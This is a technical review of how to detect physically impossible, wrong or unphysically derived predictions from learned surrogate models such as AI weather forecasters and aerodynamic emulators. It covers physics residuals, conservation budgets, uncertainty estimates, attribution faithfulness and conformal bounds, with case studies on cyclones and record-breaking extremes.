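# Detecting physically impossible predictions in learned surrogate models with explanations and uncertainty

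## Surrogate models, known physics and the signals available for checking a prediction

A surrogate model, or emulator, is a fast learned model that imitates a slow physical simulation or a measured physical system. Engineers and scientists usually compute the behaviour of air, water, heat or materials with a solver, a program that solves the governing equations on a fine grid, which takes a lot of computation. Instead of solving the equations, a surrogate learns which output goes with which input from examples produced by a simulator or measured on the real system. It can then predict the output for a new input in seconds or minutes. *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (Semenova, 2025) lists climate modelling, electric motors, epidemiology, groundwater and drug development among the fields that use surrogates.

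Because a surrogate learns from examples, it can return an answer that violates the equations. An impossible pressure, temperature or rainfall total has the same form as a valid one, so to catch it a user has to compare the prediction, or the way the model reached it, with known physics. Known physics here means the equations, conservation laws, bounds, symmetries and established cause-and-effect relations that apply to the system. The model's estimate of its error may give a further hint.

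### What a surrogate replaces, and what goes missing

Race-car design shows why engineers want surrogates. In *Faster by Design*, a joint project of IBM Research and the car maker Dallara, Thumiger, Bartezzaghi and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate called GIST on 625 simulated cases of a Le Mans prototype, which varied the car's shape and its attitude on the track. For a new case, GIST predicts air pressure and friction at every point of the car's surface, and adding these up gives drag and downforce. For one design question, the angle of the rear diffuser (the rising channel under the car's tail), GIST produced the whole curve of drag and downforce against angle in seconds on one graphics processor. The equivalent simulations would take tens of thousands of core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour).

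Producing the training examples for a surrogate can take a lot of computation. *CarBench* (2025), a benchmark for surrogates of car aerodynamics, relies on a dataset of more than eight thousand simulations that took over three million processor hours. Training each surrogate on it took less than a few hundred hours on graphics processors. This computation is worthwhile for a user who needs many more predictions than the dataset has simulations, but not for one who needs only a handful.

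The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model, AIFS, alongside its physical model. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. To forecast further, it uses its own predictions as input. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025). AIFS is trained mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a physical model, so it imitates the measured atmosphere as much as it imitates a simulation.

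The equations of a traditional forecast model ensure properties such as conservation of mass and positive values where only positive values make sense. Moldovan and colleagues note that a learned model does not guarantee these properties by default. Developers can build in some of these guarantees, but most AI weather models do not enforce conservation laws. One reason, according to *WIND* (2026), is that ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass and energy either, because merging observations into it disturbs the balance.

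Solvers make errors too. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison project for weather prediction, notes that closing the energy budget is hard even for established physical models. A surrogate trained on simulations inherits the solver's errors and adds more. The usual benchmark scores measure only the added errors, because they compare the surrogate with the simulation rather than with a real car or storm.

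In a solver, an engineer can follow, term by term, how a change of shape alters the pressure. Surrogates also obscure this link between input and physical response, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. They warn that accuracy may fall once a query leaves the range of the training data. In the race-car study, for example, the diffuser curve extends to an angle of four degrees, although no training case was near that value, and the prediction there looks like any other.

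The word "surrogate" has another meaning in explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable. Some explanation methods approximate a complicated network's behaviour around one prediction with a simple model that people can read, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and call the simple model a surrogate. Palar and colleagues use the word only for emulators, which are built to imitate physics quickly and are usually opaque networks themselves. This is the relevant sense when the concern is predictions that break physical laws.

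### Three kinds of failure

An impossible output can be identified without knowing the model's inputs, because the output itself violates known physics. For example, the version of AIFS that ECMWF used before February 2025 frequently forecast negative rainfall. In some places, it also forecast more convective rain (rain from rising columns of warm air) than total rain.

Detecting other impossible outputs takes some arithmetic. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes checks for forecasts in which the total mass of dry air drifts from day to day, and for wind that does not match the pressure. A deep low-pressure system without the winds that should circle it may look realistic in the pressure map or the wind map alone. These checks require only the model's output.

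Developers now block many of the crudest cases. The revised AIFS passes rainfall through a final layer that turns negative values into zero, and *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes a newer model that still needs explicit constraints against negative humidity and rain. Such bounds do not make a model conserve mass or energy, and Moldovan and colleagues did not attempt to enforce either. Clipping values after the forecast can also hide a warning sign, because the clipped map shows an ordinary dry spot where the raw output was negative.

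A wrong response is harder to spot because the prediction could occur in nature, even though it cannot follow from the given input. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models that simulate the atmosphere above a prescribed sea surface. One test warmed the sea everywhere by two or four degrees. Physics-based models respond with warmer air over the sea and still warmer air over land, but three of the eight AI models predicted that the land would cool.

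A temperature map from one of those three runs would pass any test of its values alone, because cool land is not unusual. The fault shows only when the map is compared with the input that produced it. Judging the map also takes more than a simple bound. No one has observed a uniformly warmed ocean, so the expected answer comes from physical reasoning and physical models. The organisers had expected large errors because the test lies well outside the training data.

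Unphysical dependence means that a model relies on inputs, or on a direction of influence, that physics rules out, even though its predictions may be accurate. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, discuss networks that calculate how rising moist air heats and moistens its surroundings in a coarse climate model. Rain and humid air high in the atmosphere tend to occur together. A network may therefore treat the humidity as a cause of the rain, when it is probably the convection bringing the rain that moistens the air above. The predicted rainfall will still be accurate as long as the two occur together.

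Two points on opposite faces of a thin wing can be millimetres apart, yet air has to travel around the edge to get from one to the other. Several rival surrogates are inaccurate on thin parts, and Thumiger and colleagues think this is likely because the models let such points influence each other directly. They did not isolate this cause.

While the predictions remain good, one can detect this kind of dependence only by examining how the model uses its inputs, because it doesn't show in the output or in the pairing of input and output. Ordinary validation is little help. Yao, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* that if two inputs rise and fall together in both the training and test data, a model can use one as a proxy for the other and still score well.

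The proxy fails when the two inputs stop varying together, and the model's unphysical dependence then produces a wrong response. Earlier versions of ACE, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from records in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide increased together. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* that these versions behaved unphysically when a user changed one by a large amount without the other. But a wrong response is not enough to identify its cause. The AI models in the warmed-ocean comparison did not receive carbon dioxide as an input, so this shortcut cannot explain the cooling they predicted over land.

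### Four sources of evidence

The physics residual is the amount left over when a user puts a prediction into the governing equation; zero means that the prediction satisfies the equation. Checks of total mass, total energy or the balance between wind and pressure apply the same idea to other laws. None of these checks requires a new run of the solver.

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how wrong its prediction may be. One common method is to train an ensemble of several models on the same task and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Thumiger and colleagues want to add such estimates to GIST so that engineers have a criterion for when to return to the full simulation.

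An attribution scores each input's contribution to a prediction. A sensitivity measures how much a chosen output would change if an input changed slightly. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, stress that a network's sensitivities describe the network and not the physical system, so they are informative about physics only when someone compares them with a physical reference (an explanation computed from the equations without the network) or with established physical knowledge.

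Attention weights and internal features are signals from inside the network. GIST and AIFS use transformer components, which mix information from different parts of the input according to numbers called attention weights. A user can draw these weights as a map. Researchers also search the network's intermediate values for internal features, which are patterns that track something physical, such as a front or a vortex. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) caution in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that inspections of learned features often remain visual and qualitative, and are hard to connect with physically meaningful quantities.

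### Two distinctions needed to read them

High uncertainty can come from a lack of knowledge or data, or from noise in the data. The first kind is called epistemic, and more data could reduce it. For example, a few new simulations would help at the diffuser angle with no training case nearby. The second kind, usually called aleatoric, arises when instrument error, or motion too fine for the grid to represent, gives different outcomes for inputs that look identical. More examples of the same kind will not narrow that spread. A user deciding whether to recompute a prediction is usually interested in the epistemic uncertainty. Some authors use these terms differently. Palar and colleagues, for instance, describe the uncertainty in a surrogate's approximation as "aleatoric", a term most writers keep for noise.

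Neither quantity measures whether a prediction obeys the laws of physics. If all the members of an ensemble have learned the same mistake, their predictions will agree and the estimated uncertainty will be low.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes, and plausible if it looks right to an expert. A plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised this distinction in 2020, according to *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), and much of the later work on it concerns language models. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg. It is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing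 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on differing assumptions.

Suppose an attribution map shows that a surrogate's predicted rain depends on humidity high in the atmosphere, and a meteorologist objects that this is backwards. The map may be faithful and the surrogate may have the causality reversed, or the surrogate may be sound and the map may misdescribe it. The meteorologist can't tell which from the map alone. A map that matches textbook physics but misdescribes the network is more dangerous, because it gives the meteorologist no reason to look further.

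Palar and colleagues treat explanation and uncertainty estimates as complementary and warn against confusing their roles. The signals detect different failures, and a decision to accept or recompute a prediction may need several of them. The following are the failures each signal can detect in principle, assuming the signal itself is sound.

| Signal | Impossible output | Wrong response | Unphysical dependence |
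|---|---|---|---|
| Physics residual and related checks | Yes, if the check covers the broken law | Only if the check ties the output to the given input | No; an accurate output passes whatever it depended on |
| Predictive uncertainty | Indirectly, if the estimate rises where the model fails | Indirectly, mostly for inputs unlike the training data | Rarely; only if ensemble members learned different dependences |
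| Attribution, including sensitivity | No; it may help to trace the cause | Sometimes, by showing that the model ignores or misreads an input | Yes, if it is faithful and a physical reference or firm physical knowledge exists |
| Attention and internal features | No | At most a hint | A hint that needs a separate test |

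## How a surrogate comes to give a confident but impossible answer

A deterministic surrogate returns one value for each quantity and no error estimate, so its user sees only a precise number. A probabilistic surrogate returns a range, usually as a set of alternative predictions, and a narrow range indicates confidence. Because the range comes from the same training as the prediction, a gap in the training data or objective can make the prediction wrong and still leave the range narrow.

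### A training goal without physics

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until a score called the loss is small. Many weather models use the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded values at each grid point. This loss has no term for mass or energy, so two forecasts that are equally close to the data get the same loss even if only one of them conserves mass.

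When one starting state could lead to several outcomes, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that users cannot treat such an average as a physically consistent state of the atmosphere.

A tropical cyclone shows why. Above the layer of air near the ground, the pressure gradient in a cyclone roughly balances the effects of the Earth's rotation and of the wind's curved path. This gradient-wind balance is

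g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where r is the distance from the storm's centre, Z the height of a surface of constant pressure, V the wind speed, g gravity, and f the strength of the rotation effect. Suppose the wind at some radius is equally likely to turn out as 20 or 60 metres per second. The average wind is 40, and its square is 1,600. But the average pressure slope reflects the average of 400 and 3,600, which is 2,000. The averaged pressure field therefore calls for more wind than the averaged wind field contains, although each of the two possible storms was in balance. Conservation of total mass survives averaging because it involves no squares or products.

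Real forecasts do show an imbalance. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, examined strong cyclones forecast by FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, wind and pressure did not match, although they do in the ERA5 data used to train the model. This mismatch counts as an impossible output, but the study does not establish whether averaging causes it.

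Probabilistic models need not average over possible outcomes, but their losses can also leave out the laws that connect one quantity to another. Google trains WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, on a score that compares the predicted range with the outcome separately for each variable and place, so narrow ranges for wind and pressure don't guarantee that the two fit together. In practice, the model does better than its loss requires. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.83 between peak wind and lowest pressure in the model's cyclones, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, since it checks only whether stronger winds come with lower pressures.

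### Shortcuts in the training data

A model takes a shortcut when it uses one input as a proxy for another, and training does not remove the shortcut if the two inputs always match in the training data. Suppose an output equals the sea temperature T, and carbon dioxide C, measured on a suitable scale, was equal to T throughout the training period. A model that predicts wT + (1 − w)C then fits every example perfectly for any w, so the loss does not favour the correct value, w = 1. If a user later raises C by one unit and leaves T alone, the prediction changes by 1 − w when it should not change at all. Early versions of the climate emulator ACE had trouble with this kind of request.

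If the model also learned to estimate its own error, it would estimate a small error for its wrong response, because the training error was zero for every w. An ensemble would show the problem only if its members happened to settle on different values of w.

Separately built models can also fail on the same cases. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that three AI weather models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events. They suggest that shared biases from common training data may be responsible. These shared errors make agreement between the models weaker evidence that they are right, though they do not prove that the models use a shortcut.

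### Many functions fit the same data

A network can fit a sine function closely on the interval where it was trained and still predict it badly outside. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a network with five hidden layers on values of sin(x) between −π and π. Inside that interval, its average error was 0.3% of the average size of the function. Over the next full wave, from π to 3π, the error rose to 156%, compared with 100% for predicting zero everywhere. The network's curve continued smoothly and eventually levelled off, while the sine kept oscillating.

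Other functions fit the training interval almost as well as the sine does. One is the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

At x = π, the edge of the interval, the polynomial differs from the sine by only 0.007. At 3π, where the sine is zero, the polynomial is about 796, which is an impossible output because a sine never exceeds one. A curve that levels off at 0.5 would pass a range check but still be wrong almost everywhere.

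Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well data from the training interval can show which continuation is right. Suppose two candidate functions differ by ε (as a root mean square) over that interval, and there are n data points with noise of standard deviation σ. Whatever test one uses, for at least one of the candidates the probability of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(√n ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 points and an ε of one hundredth of σ, the limit is 52%, barely better than a coin toss. The limit also applies to validation data from the same interval, so a good validation score cannot show which continuation is right. A few points from just outside the interval can be much more informative, because the candidates differ more there.

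The sine experiment had no noise, so in principle the data could have ruled out the polynomial. The network still failed because nothing in its training favoured a periodic curve.

The same study includes a physical case outside weather, Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. A network trained on the raw values departed from the true periods for orbits wider than about half the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Kepler's law is a straight line in the logarithms of these values, and a straight-line fit to the logarithms followed the true periods throughout. The network's mistakes are wrong responses because another planet could plausibly have the predicted period, but not one on that orbit.

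A probabilistic model may not return a wider range of predictions for an unfamiliar input. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) explain why in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*. They study flow matching, which generates predictions by moving random noise along paths that depend on the input. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a slightly invalid input produces nearly the same well-behaved paths as a valid one. The model then returns a coherent, narrow range of plausible predictions. The paper proves that the change in the paths is at most a constant times the distance between the valid and invalid inputs, so the bound is more informative for invalid inputs close to valid ones than for distant ones.

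### Cyclones stronger than any in training

Sun and colleagues tested extrapolation in a full weather model by removing strong storms from its training data. They trained FourCastNet, which predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so for one version they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This excluded roughly all samples with Category 3 to 5 cyclones.

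That removed a quarter of the data. To rule out the smaller dataset as the problem, the team trained a control version on an equally small set that kept all the strong storms. For two more versions, the team removed strong storms from only one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Including the full dataset, there were five training sets, and the team trained five networks on each, starting from different random values.

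The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. For each storm, every network produced forecasts from 51 slightly different starting states. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. In almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts of Lee, and in all of them the storm weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days.

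A user who measured uncertainty by the spread of those 255 forecasts would have found them agreeing that Lee would stay below Category 5. Sun and colleagues stress that the model gave no sign of its error. Its prediction of a moderate Category 3 storm was wrong but physically possible, since the atmosphere ordinarily produces such storms. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm already stronger than any in the training set, the networks weakened it toward the intensities in that set.

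Standard scores did not reveal the problem. The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones. A check on gradient-wind balance would not have singled it out either. The winds and pressures were about as inconsistent in the full version's good forecasts as in the bad ones, so in this case physical inconsistency did not indicate whether a forecast was wrong.

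The reduced training set still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals from storms outside the tropics, so a lack of low pressures does not fully explain the failure. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and wind and pressure are related differently in the two. A check that each input variable lies within its global training range could therefore have accepted the inputs.

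The experiment is unusually clean because the researchers controlled the model's training data. However, it covers only one deterministic model and one kind of extreme event. Sun and colleagues expect similar limits in newer models that learn in the same way, but they did not test this.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same weakness in ordinary forecasts. They used ERA5 to find the highest and lowest values for each place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017, then collected every 2020 value that fell outside that range on land, excluding Antarctica. This gave them 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can produce many of these records because neighbouring grid cells count separately.

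Zhang and colleagues compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

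Two studies from October 2026 challenge that conclusion, partly on statistical grounds. Suppose a forecast correctly gives the average temperature as 38 degrees, and actual temperatures scatter around it. The forecast is then at least two degrees too low on every day above 40 degrees, and at least four degrees too low on every day above 42. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an error growing with the record margin is not evidence of a cap, since even an ideal forecast of the average would show it.

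HRES is a single simulated future and does not shrink toward the average in this way. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records it was above the mean of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. Scoring only record-breaking days favours such a forecast, because false alarms on other days do not count. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and also compared the models with measures that include false alarms, on which HRES again did better.

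Both October studies examined probabilistic models, which Zhang and colleagues had expected to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same data. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast on heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45% of the observed records lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for GenCast. The gap was smaller when the models were compared with weather station measurements. The physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63% of station records entirely, and the AI models missed 50 to 52%.

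Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four probabilistic AI models with the same physics-based ensemble, using a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. For forecasts two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34% better on heat records and 34 to 41% better on cold records. Results for wind records were mixed, and one of the four models did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records came from days when no record fell, so it mostly reflects fewer false alarms. Evidence on the most extreme heat is limited, because only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly extremes.

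The choice of reference data can also reverse the rankings. When Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against ERA5 instead of ECMWF's operational analyses, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. Only about half of the 622,799 record-breaking cases in ERA5 that year also appear in the operational analyses.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconcile some of these findings in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. They found that most errors by deterministic AI models are missed extremes, while most errors by HRES are false alarms, so which one scores better depends on how heavily the score penalises each kind of error. The differences came mainly from systematic over- or underprediction, and less from an inability to tell dangerous situations from ordinary ones. Consistent with this, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models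 for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that once all forecasts receive the same statistical correction, GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative about extremes in most settings.

The evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI weather models cannot forecast beyond past records, though Wessel and colleagues note that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. The misses that Zhang and colleagues counted are still errors for anyone who reads a deterministic forecast as the expected weather. If a model forecasts 38 degrees and the day reaches 42, the forecast is wrong but looks like a normal summer day, whether the cause is averaging or a failure to extrapolate.

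### Good tracks and narrow ranges

Chalumeau and colleagues tested whether three probabilistic models had also overcome the weakness with cyclones, using 178 storms (125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025). Each model produced about 50 alternative forecasts per storm. On the 2025 storms they could score, WeatherNext 2 predicted the storm's location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases.

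WeatherNext 2 and GenCast predicted the storms' paths well but were overconfident about wind. Their peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, and their forecast ranges were too narrow. Across the areas that the storms swept, the strongest wind in the reference data exceeded all the alternative forecasts too often. The physics-based ensemble, by contrast, had too much spread in 2025.

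Unlike models tested by removing storms from the training data, these models had seen strong cyclones. The training data are still a likely contributor. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and both models trained on ERA5 before a second round of training on ECMWF's operational analyses. Their storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. A model trained on storms that are too weak can be confidently wrong about real ones while remaining consistent with its training data. The study does not prove that this is the cause.

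### When learned models extrapolate well

In the sine experiment, Aguilar and colleagues fixed the extrapolation just by giving the network sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x. The error between π and 3π fell from 156% to 0.3%. These two inputs trace a circle, and the next wave covers the same circle again, so the network was tested on inputs like those it was trained on. The same change reduced the error of TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables of data, from 226% to 0.1% without retraining.

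Sun and colleagues found something similar with storms. Networks whose training data left out strong storms only in the Western Pacific still predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify. On 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. They could generalize from the strong Atlantic storms in their training data, which work in the same way. Zhang and colleagues mention another success, GraphCast's forecast of the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which may have resembled past extremes in other regions. Local heat records may be easier to predict than the storms in the cyclone test for the same reason, since Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a record in one place can resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data.

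In these cases, whether the event counted as new depended on how it was described, and the right description is not always obvious beforehand. Training examples of low pressure outside the tropics seemed relevant to tropical cyclones, but they did not help.

Suitable inputs are not always enough either. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on y = x² between 1 and 2 and tested them up to 10. Taking logarithms of x and y turns this relation into a straight line. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3%, while a neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83%. The logarithms of the new inputs still lay outside the training range, so accurate predictions depended on using a model that continues in a straight line beyond that range.

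### Errors that feed on themselves

A forecast model such as FourCastNet reaches five days ahead by taking 20 six-hour steps, each of which starts from the previous prediction. Suppose every step adds an error b and multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps, the total is

b(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

If a is 1, the error after twenty steps is 20b. If a is 1.1, it is 57b. If a is 0.9, the error levels off near 10b. A low single-step error gives little information about a, because single-step tests start the model from real states of the atmosphere rather than from its own slightly wrong predictions.

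Some of the FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones did reach pressures of 970 hectopascals, but only because those runs had become unstable and were about to blow up. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to the inputs during training to keep the forecasts stable. A blow-up produces impossible output that is easy to notice, but errors can also accumulate less noticeably. In the cyclone tests of Chalumeau and colleagues, WeatherNext 2's pressure maps contained slightly too much fine detail after 12 hours, and the excess grew over the forecast.

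A surrogate's confidence need not fall as it takes its own predictions as input. FourCastNet's input is a complete state of the atmosphere that isn't marked as measured or predicted, so the twentieth step processes its input exactly as the first did. Running many forecasts in parallel reveals errors that differ from run to run, but not a bias that all the runs share.

### Searches that find the surrogate's mistakes

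Engineers often use a surrogate to search through many designs for the best one. Such a search favours good designs, but also designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 1,000 car shapes all have the same true drag, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%. The lowest predicted drag will be, on average, about 3.2% below the true drag, and this apparent improvement is entirely due to error.

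In this example, the surrogate's stated uncertainty of 1% is correct on average across all the shapes. It is far too small for the winning shape, because the search selected that shape partly for its error. The typical result is a wrong but plausible answer, since a drag figure 3% below the others would look like a modest success. A less constrained search could end at an impossible output, such as negative drag.

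Searches can also follow the surrogate's gradient, which shows how to change the input to move the output in a desired direction. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used this method with a learned weather model to create plausible storms that no one has observed. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the simulated storm turned west as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's.

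Such storms are useful for emergency planning if the atmosphere could produce them. But the same procedure would also find starting conditions for which the model predicts a more extreme storm than the atmosphere would produce, and those forecast maps could look just as realistic. Running a physics-based model from the altered starting conditions would provide a separate check.

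## Testing the output against the governing equations

The most direct check on a prediction is its physics residual, the amount left over in the governing equation. Write the equation as D(u) = b, where u is the unknown field (a temperature or a velocity at every point), D is the combination of derivatives and products that the physics prescribes, and b holds the known sources. If the surrogate predicts û, the residual is

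r = D(û) − b

### Computing a residual on a grid

Most surrogates return values on a grid, so the user has to estimate the derivatives from neighbouring values. With grid spacing h, the usual finite-difference formulas are

∂u/∂x ≈ (u₊ − u₋) / 2h

∂²u/∂x² ≈ (u₊ − 2u₀ + u₋) / h²

where u₀ is the value at a grid point and u₋ and u₊ are the values on either side. Time derivatives work the same way, with successive outputs in place of neighbouring points.

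Once the temperatures settle in a metal rod that is hot at one end, cold at the other and insulated along its sides, they obey d²T/dx² = 0, so they change linearly along the rod. If a surrogate predicts 20, 31 and 40 degrees at three points spaced 0.1 metres apart, the residual at the middle point is (20 − 62 + 40) / 0.01, or −200 degrees per square metre. A middle value of 30 would give a residual of zero.

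*NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) applies the same method to surrogates that predict steady air flow around aerofoils (wing cross-sections). One of its residuals is ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y, where u and v are the two components of the air velocity. This residual is nonzero wherever the predicted flow creates or destroys air. Two more residuals test the balance of forces, one in each direction. The check takes about one millisecond per case, compared with 3.8 seconds for the prediction and roughly 25 minutes on 16 processor cores for the original simulation.

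### Budgets, bounds and symmetries

Some useful checks need no spatial derivatives. Suppose water enters a tank at 2.0 kilograms per second and leaves at 1.7, so the stored mass must grow at 0.3. If a surrogate predicts growth of 0.5, then 0.2 kilograms per second, or 720 kilograms per hour, has no source. The gap would be just as large if five ensemble members agreed, all predicting growth between 0.49 and 0.51.

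A budget can also close by accident. If the surrogate also predicts the outflow and wrongly gives 1.5, a growth of 0.5 balances the budget. When a budget fails to close, the cause may be an error in the list of flows, such as a missing pipe.

The total mass of dry air barely changes over a few days, which makes it a convenient check on weather models. The mass of dry air above each square metre is the surface pressure divided by gravity, minus the mass of the water vapour. Kasteleyn and colleagues fitted a trend to the global total over ten-day forecasts and found that GraphCast lost about 0.003% of its dry air per day. Water is harder to judge because evaporation and rain change the total, so they compared each model's trend with the trend in ERA5. Relative to ERA5, GraphCast gained about 0.18% of its water per day and Pangu-Weather lost 0.27%.

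The same study found almost no loss of dry air in NeuralGCM, which combines a physical solver with neural networks. However, the calculation for that model used surface pressure from ERA5, which weakens this evidence.

Drifts can be much larger. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* reports a one-day run of the learned model STRATA alongside SCREAM, a physics-based model:

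| Change after 24 hours | STRATA | SCREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Dry-air mass | +0.51% | 0.00% |
| Water vapour | +4.82% | +0.30% |
| Total energy | +0.76% | −0.01% |

The water and energy figures leave out the flows through the Earth's surface and the top of the atmosphere, so they are not closed budgets. Dry air has no comparable flows. A 0.51% gain in dry air mass is equivalent to raising the planet's average surface pressure by about 5 hectopascals in a day.

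Bounds are even simpler to check, because the user only has to compare each value with its limits. *FluxNet* (2026) gives the examples of water depth, which cannot be negative, and concentration, which cannot exceed saturation. This check cannot detect errors that stay within the limits.

Symmetry tests require a second run of the surrogate. Rotating a square basin of water and its waves by 90 degrees should rotate the later waves by 90 degrees and change nothing else. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (Huang and Greenberg, 2025) defines this property, called equivariance, as f(Tw) = T f(w), where f is the surrogate, w its input and T the rotation. A user can predict from both the original and the rotated input, rotate the second prediction back, and compare the two. If they differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement does not show that they are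 right, because a surrogate that predicts flat water for every input would also pass.

### Turning residuals into calibrated bounds

Finite differences are approximate, so even good predictions leave some residual, and the user has to decide how large a residual to accept. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar et al., 2025) sets this limit with conformal prediction, a method that uses past scores to compute a bound that holds at a chosen rate. The score is the absolute value of the residual, |D(û) − b|.

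The user first runs the surrogate on n calibration inputs and computes the score for each. To get a bound that a fraction 1 − α of new predictions should meet, the user sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. With only 10 cases, k would be 11, so no finite bound can promise 95%.

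The formula works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. Barring ties, the chance that its score is no larger than q is therefore k/(n + 1), which is the exact coverage that *Conformalized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2024) quotes. This holds for any surrogate and any error distribution.

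Gopakumar and colleagues call the method data-free because calibration needs no correct answers. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the more usual, data-driven version to surrogates. In that version, the score is the difference between the prediction and the solver's output. For the aerofoils, running the solver on 100 calibration cases would take about 42 hours on 16 cores. Both versions can cover inputs unlike the training data, provided the calibration inputs resemble the new ones. With the residual score, a user can recalibrate for a new set of inputs just by running the surrogate on them.

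However, if the surrogate does badly on the new inputs, its residuals grow, q grows with them, and 95% of its predictions still fall within the bound. The bound reflects only which residuals are typical for this surrogate on these inputs, and those may be large. A user who wants to catch this also has to check the size of q.

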